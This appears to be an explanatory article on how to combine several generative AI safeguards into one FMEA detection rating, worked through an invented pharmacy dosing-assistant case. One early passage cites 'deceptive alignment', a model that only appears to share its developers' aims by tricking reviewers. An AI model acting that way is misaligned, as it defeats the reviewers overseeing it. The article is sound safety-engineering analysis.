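# Rating several generative AI safeguards together in an FMEA detection column

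## The worksheet, the four safeguards and a worked case

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product or process could fail before it does. A team lists the possible failures on a worksheet, one to a row. The team rates each failure for how bad it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how poorly the existing checks would catch it, then focuses on the worst-rated rows. The method dates back to a 1949 United States military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

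Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt FMEA and several other reliability methods to AI systems in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Most of FMEA transfers easily, but the detection rating is awkward. A product built on generative AI (a model that composes text or images in reply to a request) usually has several safeguards running at once, while the worksheet has room for only one detection rating per row. A team can copy in the rating of its best safeguard, multiply the safeguards' miss rates together, or count the failures that all of them miss. These methods can give quite different results for the same product.

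### From cause to effect

A row describes a cause, the failure mode it leads to, and the effect that follows. A failure mode is a specific way in which the system can fail to do what it should. One of Barsalou's examples is a headlight switch that sticks in the "on" position in cold conditions. The cause might be grease that stiffens in frost, and the effect might be a flat battery the next morning.

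Whether an event counts as a cause or a failure mode depends on which part of the system is under study. *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020) describes the car industry's convention, in which the failure mode belongs to the item the team is analysing, the cause to the components one level down, and the effect to the larger product one level up. A switch maker's failure mode therefore appears as a cause on the carmaker's worksheet.

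Rows for AI systems look much the same. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills one in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is a training process that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for.

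Pan and colleagues give a more everyday chain of events. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component seems to have failed. This chain is hard to fit into a worksheet that treats failures one at a time, and Barsalou lists as a known weakness of FMEA that it neglects failures that need several events to happen together.

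### Three ratings

Each row has three ratings from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Severity rates how bad the effect is, occurrence rates how often the cause arises, and detection rates how poorly the existing controls would catch the cause or the failure mode. Controls that make a failure rarer affect the occurrence rating, while controls that catch it once it has arisen affect the detection rating.

The detection scale is easy to misread because a higher number means worse detection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes detection of deceptive alignment as "Extremely Low", which corresponds to a rating at or near 10.

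The ratings are also ordinal, which means they put things in order without measuring the gaps between them. A detection rating of 4 is better than an 8, but it does not mean that half as many failures get through. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a radiotherapy scale in which a detection rating of 1 means that 0.01% of failures go undetected and a rating of 2 means that 0.2% do, which is twenty times as many.

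If three safeguards in a stack would get ratings of 3, 4 and 6 on their own, adding, averaging or multiplying those ratings gives a meaningless number. A team has to do any arithmetic on counts or percentages of failures, then convert the result into a rating.

### From risk priority number to action priority

FMEA teams long ignored that restriction. They multiplied severity, occurrence and detection into a risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000, and dealt with the highest numbers first. Barsalou shows that this method can give very different risks the same priority. A row rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection has an RPN of 120, as does a row rated 2, 6 and 10. The first row describes a failure that could kill or seriously injure someone but is very likely to be caught, while the second describes a flaw that customers barely notice and that no check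 catches.

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) called the three rankings the essence of the method, and he wrote in a comment under his own column that "All RPN numbers are nonsense". One workaround practitioners used under the older approach, according to Quality Digest (2020), was to require attention for any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

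The car industry's standard-setters eventually dropped the risk priority number (RPN). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) is a not-for-profit body that the three largest North American carmakers founded in 1982, and it now has more than 4,800 member companies. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008) already suggested that teams should not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) had its own manual, so suppliers who sold to both American and European carmakers had to rate the same failures on two sets of tables. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that this caused some confusion.

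In June 2019 the two bodies published a joint handbook with new rating tables and a method called action priority "to replace RPN" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three ratings in a table, rather than multiplying them, and reads off a label of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so Barsalou's two rows with an RPN of 120 are labelled high and low respectively.

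If a row is labeled high, the team must improve its controls or record a strong justification for leaving them alone. If the label is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team may leave the row as it is. Barsalou cautions that the labels rank the need for action, not the size of the risk.

Action priority labels and an RPN threshold pick out different rows. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the labels with an RPN threshold of 100, which one FMEA textbook recommends. Of the rows with a high action priority, 7.8% had an RPN below 100, so a team using the threshold would have passed over them. Of the low-priority rows, 13.2% had an RPN of 100 or more. These ratings were simulated, and the proportions in real worksheets will differ from company to company.

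The RPN is still in use. SAE International (2021) added action priority to J1739, the engineering society's FMEA standard, but Barsalou notes that users of the standard may still choose either method. Richard Harpster, an FMEA consultant, replied to Rowzee's article in 2020 that only one of the three big American carmakers had so far published a requirement mentioning the new handbook, and that this carmaker still preferred the 2008 manual.

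Since action priority gives detection the least weight, it is fair to wonder whether the detection rating is worth much argument. That depends on the row. These are the labels for failures of the gravest kind, with a severity of 9 or 10, taken from Barsalou's condensed version of the handbook's table:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
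| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |

The label is high if the cause arises often, however good the checks are, and low if it practically never arises. In between, and especially at an occurrence rating of 2 or 3, the label depends on the detection rating. The team can leave a potentially fatal failure alone if detection is rated 4, but must act if it is rated 7. A well-trained generative AI product may well fall in that range, where an overgenerous detection rating could wrongly excuse the team from acting.

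### Four safeguards, in the order they act

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) gives a useful sketch of how such a product is laid out. It is a set of slides from MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, prepared for a testing office in the US Department of Defense. The systems it covers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches relevant passages from a set of documents and gives them to the language model before it writes anything. A person types a query, the system generates an output, and a person acts on it. Safeguards can be placed at each of these points. Some check the query, some check the output, and at the end a human can override or correct the output.

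Charnetzki and Pomales also rank six typical hazards for a fictional business-analysis tool. Only one, poor output that goes undetected, scores high both for technical risk and for its effect on the work.

Four safeguards are common enough to serve as a standard stack.

Refusal training acts first, because it is part of the model rather than a separate program. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests by giving a refusal or a referral instead of the content. This works only to the extent that the model treats a request as one of the kind it learned to decline. An appropriate refusal is not a defect. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system abstains or escalates to a human because its reasoning lacks support.

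A content filter is a separate classifier or set of rules that blocks inputs or outputs of listed kinds and lets everything else through. It can check the user's question before it reaches the model, or the model's draft before it reaches the user. An output filter might block any text that gives instructions for self-harm or pairs a drug with a dose above a fixed ceiling.

A grounding check compares the draft answer with the source documents supplied to the model. Often a second model does the comparison, claim by claim, and the check flags any claim that the documents don't support. The check doesn't test whether a claim is true, so an answer that faithfully repeats an out-of-date document will pass.

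Human review comes last. A person reads a draft that has passed the automated checks, with or without the sources, and approves, corrects or withholds it. The reviewer can draw on wider knowledge than the other three safeguards, including things that aren't in any document or list. Human review is also slow and expensive, and many products send only a fraction of their outputs to a reviewer.

### The pharmacy assistant

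The following case and all its figures are invented. The figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and should not be taken as typical of real safeguards.

A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. It is supposed to answer only from approved leaflets, which a search step retrieves for each question. The failure mode is an answer that gives a maximum dose above the leaflet's, for example twelve tablets a day where the leaflet allows eight. One cause is that the model takes its figure from the wrong place, such as the leaflet for a weaker tablet of the same drug. The effect is that a customer takes too much. An overdose can kill, so the severity rating belongs at the top of the scale.

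All four safeguards are in place. Refusal training makes the model decline many dosing questions and send the customer to the counter. A content filter scans each draft answer, a grounding check compares the draft with the retrieved leaflet, and a pharmacist reviews the draft before the customer sees it.

Without refusal training, the model would write 4,000 wrong answers of this kind a year. Refusal training stops 3,000 of them, leaving 1,000 for the remaining safeguards to catch.

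The chain tests each control alone to see how well it catches wrong answers. It runs all 1,000 wrong answers through the filter with everything else switched off, then through the grounding check, and then gives them to the pharmacist, mixed in with correct answers. A control's solo miss rate is the share of failures it lets through in such a test.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers it faces | Wrong answers it lets through | Share let through |
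|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Content filter | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Grounding check | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Pharmacist reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

In daily use, the grounding check receives only the drafts that the filter has passed, and the pharmacist receives only those that have passed both. A wrong answer reaches a customer if all three safeguards miss it, but the table doesn't show how many answers all three missed. It lists 200, 100 and 100 misses for the individual safeguards, without showing whether these are largely the same answers or different ones.

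The cause, failure mode and effect are already filled in for this row of the worksheet. The chain's safety team now has to choose a single detection rating from 1 to 10.

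## Prevention or detection: where each safeguard is credited

Before the pharmacy chain's team can choose a detection rating, it has to decide which of the four safeguards detect wrong answers and which prevent them. The detection rating should cover only those that detect wrong answers, because the others count toward the occurrence rating.

A prevention control stops the cause of a failure mode from arising. A detection control finds the cause or the failure mode once it has arisen. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a consultancy's course on the car industry's handbook, gives the example of a car that doesn't stop because corrosion has broken a linkage. Designing the linkage to a material standard is prevention, and putting it through an environmental stress test is detection.

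The same technique can be prevention or detection, depending on its use. Omnex treats an analysis as prevention if engineers use it to set a specification, and as detection if they use it to verify a design. Similarly, a grounding check is prevention if developers run it on old answers and use the findings to improve the search step, because the system then produces fewer wrong answers. It is detection if it runs on each new draft and stops the bad ones.

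### Sorting the four safeguards

The pharmacy assistant's failure mode is an answer with too high a dose. This failure exists as soon as the model has written the draft, which determines whether most of the safeguards are credited as prevention or detection.

| Safeguard | What exists when it acts | Rating that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A question, but no answer | Occurrence |
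| Content filter on drafts | A draft with the wrong dose | Detection |
| Grounding check | A draft with the wrong dose | Detection |
| Pharmacist reviewer | A draft with the wrong dose | Detection |

When the model declines a question, it doesn't write a dose, so it can't take the figure from the wrong leaflet. It declines certain kinds of dosing questions without detecting an error, and these probably include many that it would have answered correctly. This reduces wrong answers from 4,000 a year to 1,000, which is a change in how often the failure occurs.

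The filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist stay in the detection column even if a team defines the failure as a customer receiving the wrong answer. Under that definition, the filter seems to prevent the failure, but the wrong draft becomes the cause, and Omnex puts any control that works by detecting the cause in the detection column.

A filter on the customer's question, rather than on the draft, would be credited in the same place as refusal training, because it would act before there was an answer to inspect.

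### When a refusal counts as detection

One could reasonably put refusal training in the detection column, because a model that refuses has in some sense detected a dangerous request. Omnex's rule about detecting causes supports this view if the request is the cause.

In a different row, someone who intends harm asks how much of a drug would kill a person, and the failure mode is that the assistant answers. The cause has already arisen when the question comes in, and training the assistant will not make such people ask less often. Refusing catches the cause, so refusal training belongs under detection in that row. A prevention control would have to reduce the number of such requests, for example by restricting who can use the assistant.

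The dosing row is different because a customer who asks for the maximum dose is using the assistant as intended. The fault is in where the model gets its figure, so refusal training belongs under occurrence.

The team could still enter the request as the row's cause ("customer asks a dosing question that the model would get wrong"). The occurrence rating would then be based on 4,000 cases a year instead of 1,000, and refusal training's 25% miss rate would become part of the detection rating. The same number of customers would receive wrong answers, but the action priority could change because the table gives more weight to occurrence than to detection.

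Suppose, for illustration, that severity is 9 or 10. If refusal training is credited under occurrence, 1,000 cases a year might give an occurrence rating of 3, and the other three safeguards a detection rating of 4. The label is then low. If refusal training is credited under detection instead, 4,000 cases a year might give an occurrence rating of 4, and all four safeguards a detection rating of 3. The label is then high. Crediting refusal training under occurrence can therefore be more lenient, which is a good reason to settle the cause before looking up the label.

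Other classifications of AI safeguards are useful for finding safeguards, but they weren't designed to divide credit between two ratings and don't settle where each safeguard belongs. Charnetzki and Pomales list vetting inputs as a prevention guardrail, alongside access controls and user training, and vetting outputs as detection. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, separate structural strategies, which make a system robust by design, from reactive ones, which detect and interrupt active threats. Yet they give filters on a language model's inputs and outputs as an example of structural design.

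### Counting refusal training twice

The team must credit refusal training only once, whichever column it chooses. The number of wrong answers that reach customers is the number the model writes multiplied by the share the later checks miss. The 1,000 wrong answers in the pharmacy case are those that remain after refusal training.

Suppose for a moment that the grounding check were the only later check. It misses 10% of the 1,000 wrong answers, so 100 reach customers. The team can get this figure in two ways:

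- Counting from what the model actually writes: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100.
- Counting from what it would write without refusal training: 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 100.

Crediting refusal training as both prevention and detection counts it twice. The figure of 1,000 wrong answers already excludes the 3,000 that refusal training removed, so a team that multiplies by its miss rate again gets 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 25. The true number is 100, so the estimate leaves out 75 customers who receive a wrong answer.

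The mistake is easy to make because a list of safeguards and their miss rates doesn't show that one of them is different. Refusal training's 25% miss rate is a share of 4,000, while the other three rates are shares of 1,000. In the worksheet, the error makes the detection rating too good but leaves the occurrence rating unchanged. For a failure of the most severe kind with an occurrence rating of 3, improving the detection rating from 5 to 4 changes the label from medium to low.

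Richard Harpster, the consultant who replied to Rowzee, takes the more radical view that prevention and detection controls together establish how probable the failure mode is, so both should count toward the occurrence rating. His method is consistent because it uses only severity and occurrence to decide whether a row needs work. But a team that used his occurrence rating to look up an action priority would count every detection control twice, because the action priority table also uses the detection rating.

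Testing before release raises a similar problem. The handbook lets teams lower the occurrence rating based on the results of such tests. This allowance originally covered only ratings of 7 to 10, but the handbook's list of corrections, reproduced in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), widened it. Lowering the rating is reasonable if a test exposes a fault and the developers fix it. If the pharmacy chain improved its search step after testing, the 1,000 already reflects the improvement, so the team shouldn't also credit the test with catching the answers that the improvement removed.

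### Tests before release, checks during use

The detection column is also a problem for generative AI products because in a design FMEA, the version for products still in development, the detection rating covers tests that engineers run before release. Omnex defines the rating as a measure of how reliably a control reveals the cause or failure mode "before the item is released for production".

The handbook's scale follows from that purpose. A rating of 10 means nobody has developed a test procedure yet. According to the corrected handbook, a 7 means the test method is new and unproven but comes early enough for the company to modify its production tools. Better ratings go to proven methods that engineers apply in time to make changes. A set of trial dosing questions that the pharmacy chain runs before launch would fit somewhere on this scale, but a filter that checks every draft after launch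 has no obvious place on it.

The scale also rates controls by type rather than by the share of failures they catch. Quality Digest points out that the handbook ranks engineering controls above those that rely on people's compliance. By that standard, the grounding check might deserve a better rating than the pharmacist, although each misses 10% of the wrong answers in the chain's tests.

Process FMEA, the version for manufacturing, is a closer fit. Rowzee explains that its detection rating takes account of whether a control finds the problem at the workstation where it occurred, at a later one or at the end of the line. An AI assistant resembles a production line because it produces a new response for each customer, and the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist inspect each response before the customer receives it.

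Some practitioners have written separate scales for products in use. On one from Accendo Reliability (2018), failures that nobody can detect in service score 10, those that planned periodic testing might catch while the product is offline score 7, and those that planned periodic checks might catch while it is running score 5. This scale at least covers the right period of the product's life. But it does little to distinguish a filter that misses 20% of wrong answers from one that misses 2%, since both run all the time.

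### The handbook's supplement for monitoring

The 2019 handbook addresses this problem with FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). According to *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for AIAG (Gray, 2019), FMEA-MSR supplements the design FMEA and is meant for mechatronic systems, which combine mechanical parts with electronics and software. SAE International added a similar supplement to its standard in 2021.

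The supplement analyzes failures that arise while a customer is using the product. A monitor detects the fault, the system or the user responds, and the response replaces the original effect with a milder one. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* applies this to a car's steering, where safety mechanisms check the system while the car is in use. The design's "diagnostic coverage" depends on how well these mechanisms cover the possible faults, and is similar to the share of failures that a filter catches.

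ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* explains that two of the usual ratings change. A frequency rating replaces occurrence and covers how often the cause arises in operation. A monitoring rating replaces detection and covers how likely the cause is to be detected in operation. Proqual, a training institute, adds that the monitoring rating depends on the response as well as on whether the system or the driver notices the problem.

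The rating therefore depends partly on timing. The handbook defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time that a malfunction can last before a hazardous event occurs if no safety mechanism acts. The monitoring rating is 10 if there is no monitoring, or if monitoring and response take longer than this interval.

Much of this fits a filter that runs during use. The filter checks a draft, the response is to withhold it and send the customer to the counter, and the milder effect is a short delay instead of an overdose. The interval runs from when the model writes the wrong dose until the customer acts on it, so a filter that acts before the customer sees the draft is always in time. The pharmacist in this case is also in time. If the pharmacist instead reviewed a batch of conversations the next morning, some customers would already have taken the tablets, so that review should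 get a 10 in this row however many errors it found.

Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* notes that a system response can reduce the severity of an effect or remove the effect entirely. Lowering the severity rating because the filter turns overdoses into delays, and then also giving the filter a good monitoring rating, would be another way of crediting it in two columns. Ansys, whose software supports the method, uses the severity of the milder effect when monitoring has a rating of 1, and describes this as the handbook's rule. A filter that lets through 200 wrong answers in 1,000 is far from earning that rating. Those 200 answers are as dangerous as they would be without the filter, so severity should stay at the top of the scale.

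The supplement isn't a perfect fit because it was written for faults in components such as sensors and control units, and a wrong answer is often a single event that leaves no faulty part for a diagnostic to find. It also has its own action priority table, so a team can't put a monitoring rating into the ordinary table and expect a valid label.

That leaves a team two sensible options: fill in the supplement alongside its ordinary worksheet, or redefine the detection column to cover checks during use and state this clearly at the top. Omnex cautions that an organisation that modifies the rating tables should also review the action priority table. The pharmacy chain takes the second option, so its detection rating covers the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist as they work in daily use.

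### Credit only where a control can detect the failure

A control in the right column can still deserve no credit in a particular row, because Omnex requires controls to relate to that row's cause or failure mode. In Omnex's example of a car that doesn't stop, the failure mode has four possible causes, each with its own test. The environmental stress test gets credit in the row for corrosion but not in the row for a lock in the master cylinder, which needs a test of pressure variability.

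If the pharmacy chain added a toxicity filter, a classifier that blocks insults, threats and other abusive language, it would presumably let all 1,000 wrong answers through, because a sentence like "you can take up to twelve tablets a day" isn't abusive. That is a miss rate of 100%, so the filter's detection rating in this row should be 10, however accurate it is on abusive text. The chain's existing content filter gets credit only because it catches 800 of these answers.

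A safeguard's relevance can also change between two rows with the same effect. If the model misreads a current leaflet, the grounding check has a good chance of finding the mismatch. If the stored leaflet is out of date and allows a higher dose than the current one, there is no mismatch to find. The team should therefore rate the grounding check separately for each row, giving it credit in the first and none in the second.

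A miss rate depends on both the control and the kind of failure. Vendors often report a filter's performance on a broad mixture of harmful content, but that figure is only useful in an FMEA row whose failures resemble that mixture.

### How published analyses treat detectability

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published examples of these methods applied to a language model's output. It uses failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a close relative of FMEA, to assess summaries of patients' hospital stays. An interdisciplinary panel of eight experts listed failure modes based on the literature and their own discussions. The panel also adapted the occurrence, severity and detectability scales to five points instead of ten.

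The researchers tried the framework on 36 discharge summaries for four patients. GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, had written them from real data at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved in the second round, when it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on severity and detectability. The final framework has 14 failure modes, and the reviewers gave it a mean usability score of 79.2 out of 100.

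These results suggest that trained reviewers can score detectability consistently, which is encouraging because the detection column often depends on guesswork. But the results come from only four patients, and consistent scores can still be inaccurate. Reviewers could all agree that an error is easy to spot while busy doctors regularly overlook it, and checking this would require counting the errors that doctors miss. A team that uses a five-point scale also can't look up its scores in the handbook's action priority table, which requires ratings from 1 to 10.

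*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) deals with failures much closer to the pharmacy assistant's, though it isn't a full FMEA. The researchers examined 178 failures by a language-model system that reviewed the medication of patients in Britain's National Health Service. They separated the reasons for a failure from the form it took, much as a worksheet separates causes from failure modes. An experienced clinician then rated the harm from each failure, on a scale from none to death, as if someone had followed the system's advice without further review. The severity rating therefore excludes the benefit of human review, so a team can credit it once, under detection.

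Gutfraind and Bier described FMECA in 2025 as one of several methods that are uncommon in AI or entirely new to it, so teams have few examples to follow. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives the most useful definition of detectability for a stack of safeguards. It rates "lack of detectability" by the probability that a failure goes undetected, from less than 0.0001 (best) to more than 0.2 (worst). For the pharmacy chain, the corresponding figure is the share of the 1,000 wrong answers that get past the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist.

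## Rating by the single best control

The pharmacy chain's row now lists three detection controls: the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist. The simplest way to get one rating from them, the best-control rule, is to rate each separately and enter the lowest number, which belongs to the most effective control.

### Who teaches the rule

Omnex's course on the 2019 handbook defines the detection rating as the index "associated with the best detection control" in the row. When a row has several controls, Omnex recommends writing each control's ranking beside its description and recording the lowest. Its companion course on process FMEA (2019) gives the same instructions.

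Omnex marks several passages in these courses as quotations from the 2008 manual or material from the 2019 handbook, but not this one, so the courses don't show whether either manual contains the rule in these words. The wording is older than the 2019 handbook. *Detection* (2009), an anonymous blog post about quality control, defines detection as "the rank associated with the best detection control listed", which is nearly the same phrase. The 2008 manual is a likely source for both the post and the courses, since AIAG published it a year before the post and one of its contributors, Gregory Gruska, worked for Omnex.

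VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides on the draft joint handbook, has teams rate detection controls "according to the best fit for each detection activity". "Best fit" here seems to mean the line of the rating table that best describes a control, rather than the best of several controls. The instruction therefore covers how to rate one control, but not which rating to enter when a team has several.

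Some FMEA software applies the rule automatically. IFS's *Define FMEA Controls*, a help page for a business software package, explains that each cause can have several controls, each with its own detection ranking, and that the program uses the lowest ranking to calculate the risk priority number. A team that uses such a program follows the best-control rule even if it has never discussed it.

People who teach the rule don't always apply it consistently. In a later exercise in Omnex's process course, participants rate each effect, cause and control, then enter the "highest" index in each column. That makes sense for severity, because the worst effect sets the rating, but for detection it would select the worst control, the opposite of what the course teaches earlier. The 2009 blog post follows its definition with an instruction to assess the capabilities of all the current controls, which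 sounds more like judging them together.

### What the detection tables grade

Older detection scales graded the chance of catching a failure. Johnson's *FMECA* reproduces one for product designs that includes "very remote", "remote", "very low" and "low" chances that the design control will detect the cause or the failure mode. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* has a similar scale for manufacturing, under the heading "Probability of Failure Detection". Its best rating applies when the "current control(s)" are almost certain to detect the failure mode. This wording allows for more than one control, so a team using the scale can ask how likely all its controls together are to catch the failure.

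The 2019 tables make that question harder to ask. Quality Digest describes the new handbook's process as qualitative rather than quantitative. Its detection tables grade a control on the maturity of the method, meaning how well the company has established that it works, and on the opportunity for detection, meaning how and when it would find the failure. This is a condensed version of the process table that Omnex reproduces:

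| Rating | Maturity of the method | Opportunity for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No method exists | None |
| 9 | Unlikely to detect the failure | Random or sporadic audits |
| 8 | Not proven | Inspection by a person |
| 7 | Not proven | Detection by a machine |
| 6 | Proven | Inspection by a person |
| 5 | Proven | Detection by a semi-automated machine |
| 4 | Proven | Automated detection further down the line, with bad parts kept from leaving |
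| 3 | Proven | Automated detection at the station where the failure arises, with bad parts kept from leaving |
| 2 | Proven | A machine detects the cause before a bad part exists |
| 1 | Proven always to detect the failure, or the failure is physically impossible | – |

A method counts as proven if, for example, the plant has experience with it and repeated measurements agree well enough. The table doesn't limit how many failures a method may miss, except at the very top, where the method must always work.

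The design table works in much the same way. Among proven tests that engineers can run early enough to change the production tools, a pass-fail test rates 4, a test that continues until the part breaks rates 3, and a test that tracks how the part degrades rates 2. A test that gives engineers more information about the part gets a better rating, even if it doesn't catch a larger share of faults.

A correction to the design table shows that these ratings don't measure the percentage of faults a control catches. The change, listed by the Japanese Standards Association, redefined a rating of 7 from a proven test late in development, when a failed test might delay production, to an unproven test early in development. A company could have had to change a control's rating in June 2020 even though the control was catching as many faults as before.

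This causes a problem when the pharmacy chain picks its best control. The pharmacist is a human inspector, and Proqual notes that visual inspection can now rate 8 or 6. The filter is automated, so it would rate 7 if the chain considered it unproven and perhaps 4 if proven. If the two are equally well proven, the filter gets the better rating. If these were the only two controls, a team following the table would name the filter as the best, although it missed twice as many wrong answers as the pharmacist in the chain's tests.

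A team that has measured miss rates should use them to choose its best control. For the pharmacy chain, the grounding check and the pharmacist tie, with miss rates of 10% each.

The team also has to decide what counts as a catch, and there is little agreement on this. *The confusion on Detection Rating in FMEA* (2017), a thread on a forum for quality professionals, lists five possible meanings of the rating, all phrased as probabilities. Several people who replied favoured the probability that someone detects the failure before it affects the customer, whether or not anyone corrects it in time. On that reading, a filter that logged a dangerous draft but still sent it to the customer would get full credit. For an assistant that answers within seconds, a catch should count only if it stops the answer.

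### Reasons for taking the lowest rating

The best-control rule uses only the order of the ratings, so it is safe with ordinal numbers. Averaging is not safe with them because "there's no distance metric" for rank scores, as another article in Quality Digest puts it. Suppose one stack has controls rated 2 and 8, and another has controls rated 4 and 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, which favors the second stack. If the scale's designers had numbered the same four levels 2, 4, 7 and 8, keeping their order, the averages would be 5 and 5.5, which favors the first. The best-control rule favors the first stack under either numbering, because its lowest rating is 2 and the second stack's is 4.

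Another reason is that detection ratings can easily be too optimistic. Quality Magazine calls a typical detection table for design FMEA highly subjective and difficult to apply consistently. Omnex warns against comparing one team's ratings with another's, even for products that appear identical, because the ratings are subjective. Bauer (1999) was already offering the car industry a more objective way to rank detection in *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*.

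If a team could decide how much extra credit several controls deserve together, it would have a second opportunity to be too generous, after rating each control. It might be tempted to give five weak checks a 3 because the list looks impressive, even though none of them would get better than a 6 alone. Under the best-control rule, the list gets a 6, however long it is. The team can still overrate the best control, so the rule limits inflated ratings but doesn't eliminate them.

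The most important reason to rate by the best control is that additional controls help only if they catch failures it misses, and testing each control alone doesn't show whether they do. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the misses are independent, and a team needs some grounds for that assumption. Without those grounds, the separate tests justify crediting only the best control.

### The most that can get through

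A wrong answer reaches a customer only if the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist all miss it. The grounding check misses 100 wrong answers, so no more than 100 can reach customers. The filter's results give a weaker limit of 200.

The same argument works for any number of controls. The joint miss rate is the share of failures that every control lets through. If *J* is the joint miss rate and *m*₁, *m*₂, … *m*ₖ are the solo miss rates of *k* controls on the same failures, then:

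*J* ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂, … *m*ₖ)

For the pharmacy chain, *J* ≤ min(0.20, 0.10, 0.10) = 0.10, or at most 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers. This limit holds whether the controls have unrelated weaknesses or identical ones, so it doesn't depend on independence.

The joint miss rate reaches this limit when every failure that the best control misses also gets past all the others. Here, the grounding check and the pharmacist would have to miss the same 100 answers, and all of these would have to be among the 200 that the filter misses. Each answer that the grounding check misses but the filter or the pharmacist catches reduces the number of customers at risk by one.

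At the other extreme, the pharmacist might catch all 100 answers that the grounding check misses, so no wrong answers would get through. The results from testing each control alone are consistent with any number of wrong answers getting through, from 0 to 100. Rating by the single best control therefore assumes the worst overlap that the test results allow.

The order of the checks doesn't affect the limit either. The drafts that reach the pharmacist in daily use may be unusually hard to judge. But even if the pharmacist missed every wrong answer among them, the total couldn't exceed 100, because the grounding check has already removed the other 900. The pharmacist's 10% is a share of all 1,000 wrong answers, so it is consistent with a much worse result on the remaining 100.

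### When more than 100 get through

The proof takes the solo miss rates as given, so it holds in daily use only if the controls perform as they did in the tests. This condition can fail in several ways, each of which can make even the best-control rule too generous.

The most obvious is that the test inputs were easier than the real ones. Quality Magazine describes a car test in which engineers drive a component over rough roads to see whether it withstands impacts. The test is realistic and severe, but the component's material isn't as thin as the specification allows. A pass therefore doesn't show that the thinnest permitted component would survive. The engineers also haven't measured all the material's properties. On the article's stricter table, the test rates 6 in the thickness row and 7 in the material properties row, and ratings of 5 to 8 are common.

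The pharmacy chain avoided this problem by testing its controls on the actual 1,000 wrong answers. Suppose it had instead tested them on errors that its developers made up, such as doses ten times too high. The grounding check and the pharmacist might each miss 10% of these. But if half the real errors were only a tablet or two above the limit, and both controls missed 50% of those, the true solo miss rate would be 30% for each:

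(500 × 0.10) + (500 × 0.50) = 300 wrong answers out of 1,000

If the filter had the same weakness as the other control, it might not stop many of the wrong answers that control missed. As many as 300 could then get past both controls, but the worksheet would allow for only 100.

Partial coverage has a larger effect. If the pharmacist saw a random one in five drafts and caught 90% of the wrong answers among them, they would catch only 18% of all wrong answers. They would miss the other 82%, so entering the 10% miss rate from the test would be a serious mistake. The process table sensibly gives random or sporadic audits a 9 however good the auditor is, and the 2009 blog post warns that random quality checks are unlikely to find an isolated defect.

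A control can also become weaker because other controls are present. A pharmacist who knows that two automated checks have passed a draft may read it less carefully than in a solo test. The limit of 100 still holds here because the grounding check also has a miss rate of 10% and doesn't depend on how carefully the pharmacist reads. If the pharmacist were the only control at 10%, the limit would be much less reliable. When two controls have similar miss rates, it's safer to base the rating on the one less likely to be affected by the other controls.

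This can happen to automated checks too. A grounding check usually has a threshold for how doubtful a claim must be before the check flags it. If the pharmacist complains about false alarms, the engineers may relax the threshold, reasoning that a person reads every draft anyway. The check that let through 100 wrong answers in the test might then let through 150. The chain should test the check again after any such change, because the old miss rate was measured at the old setting.

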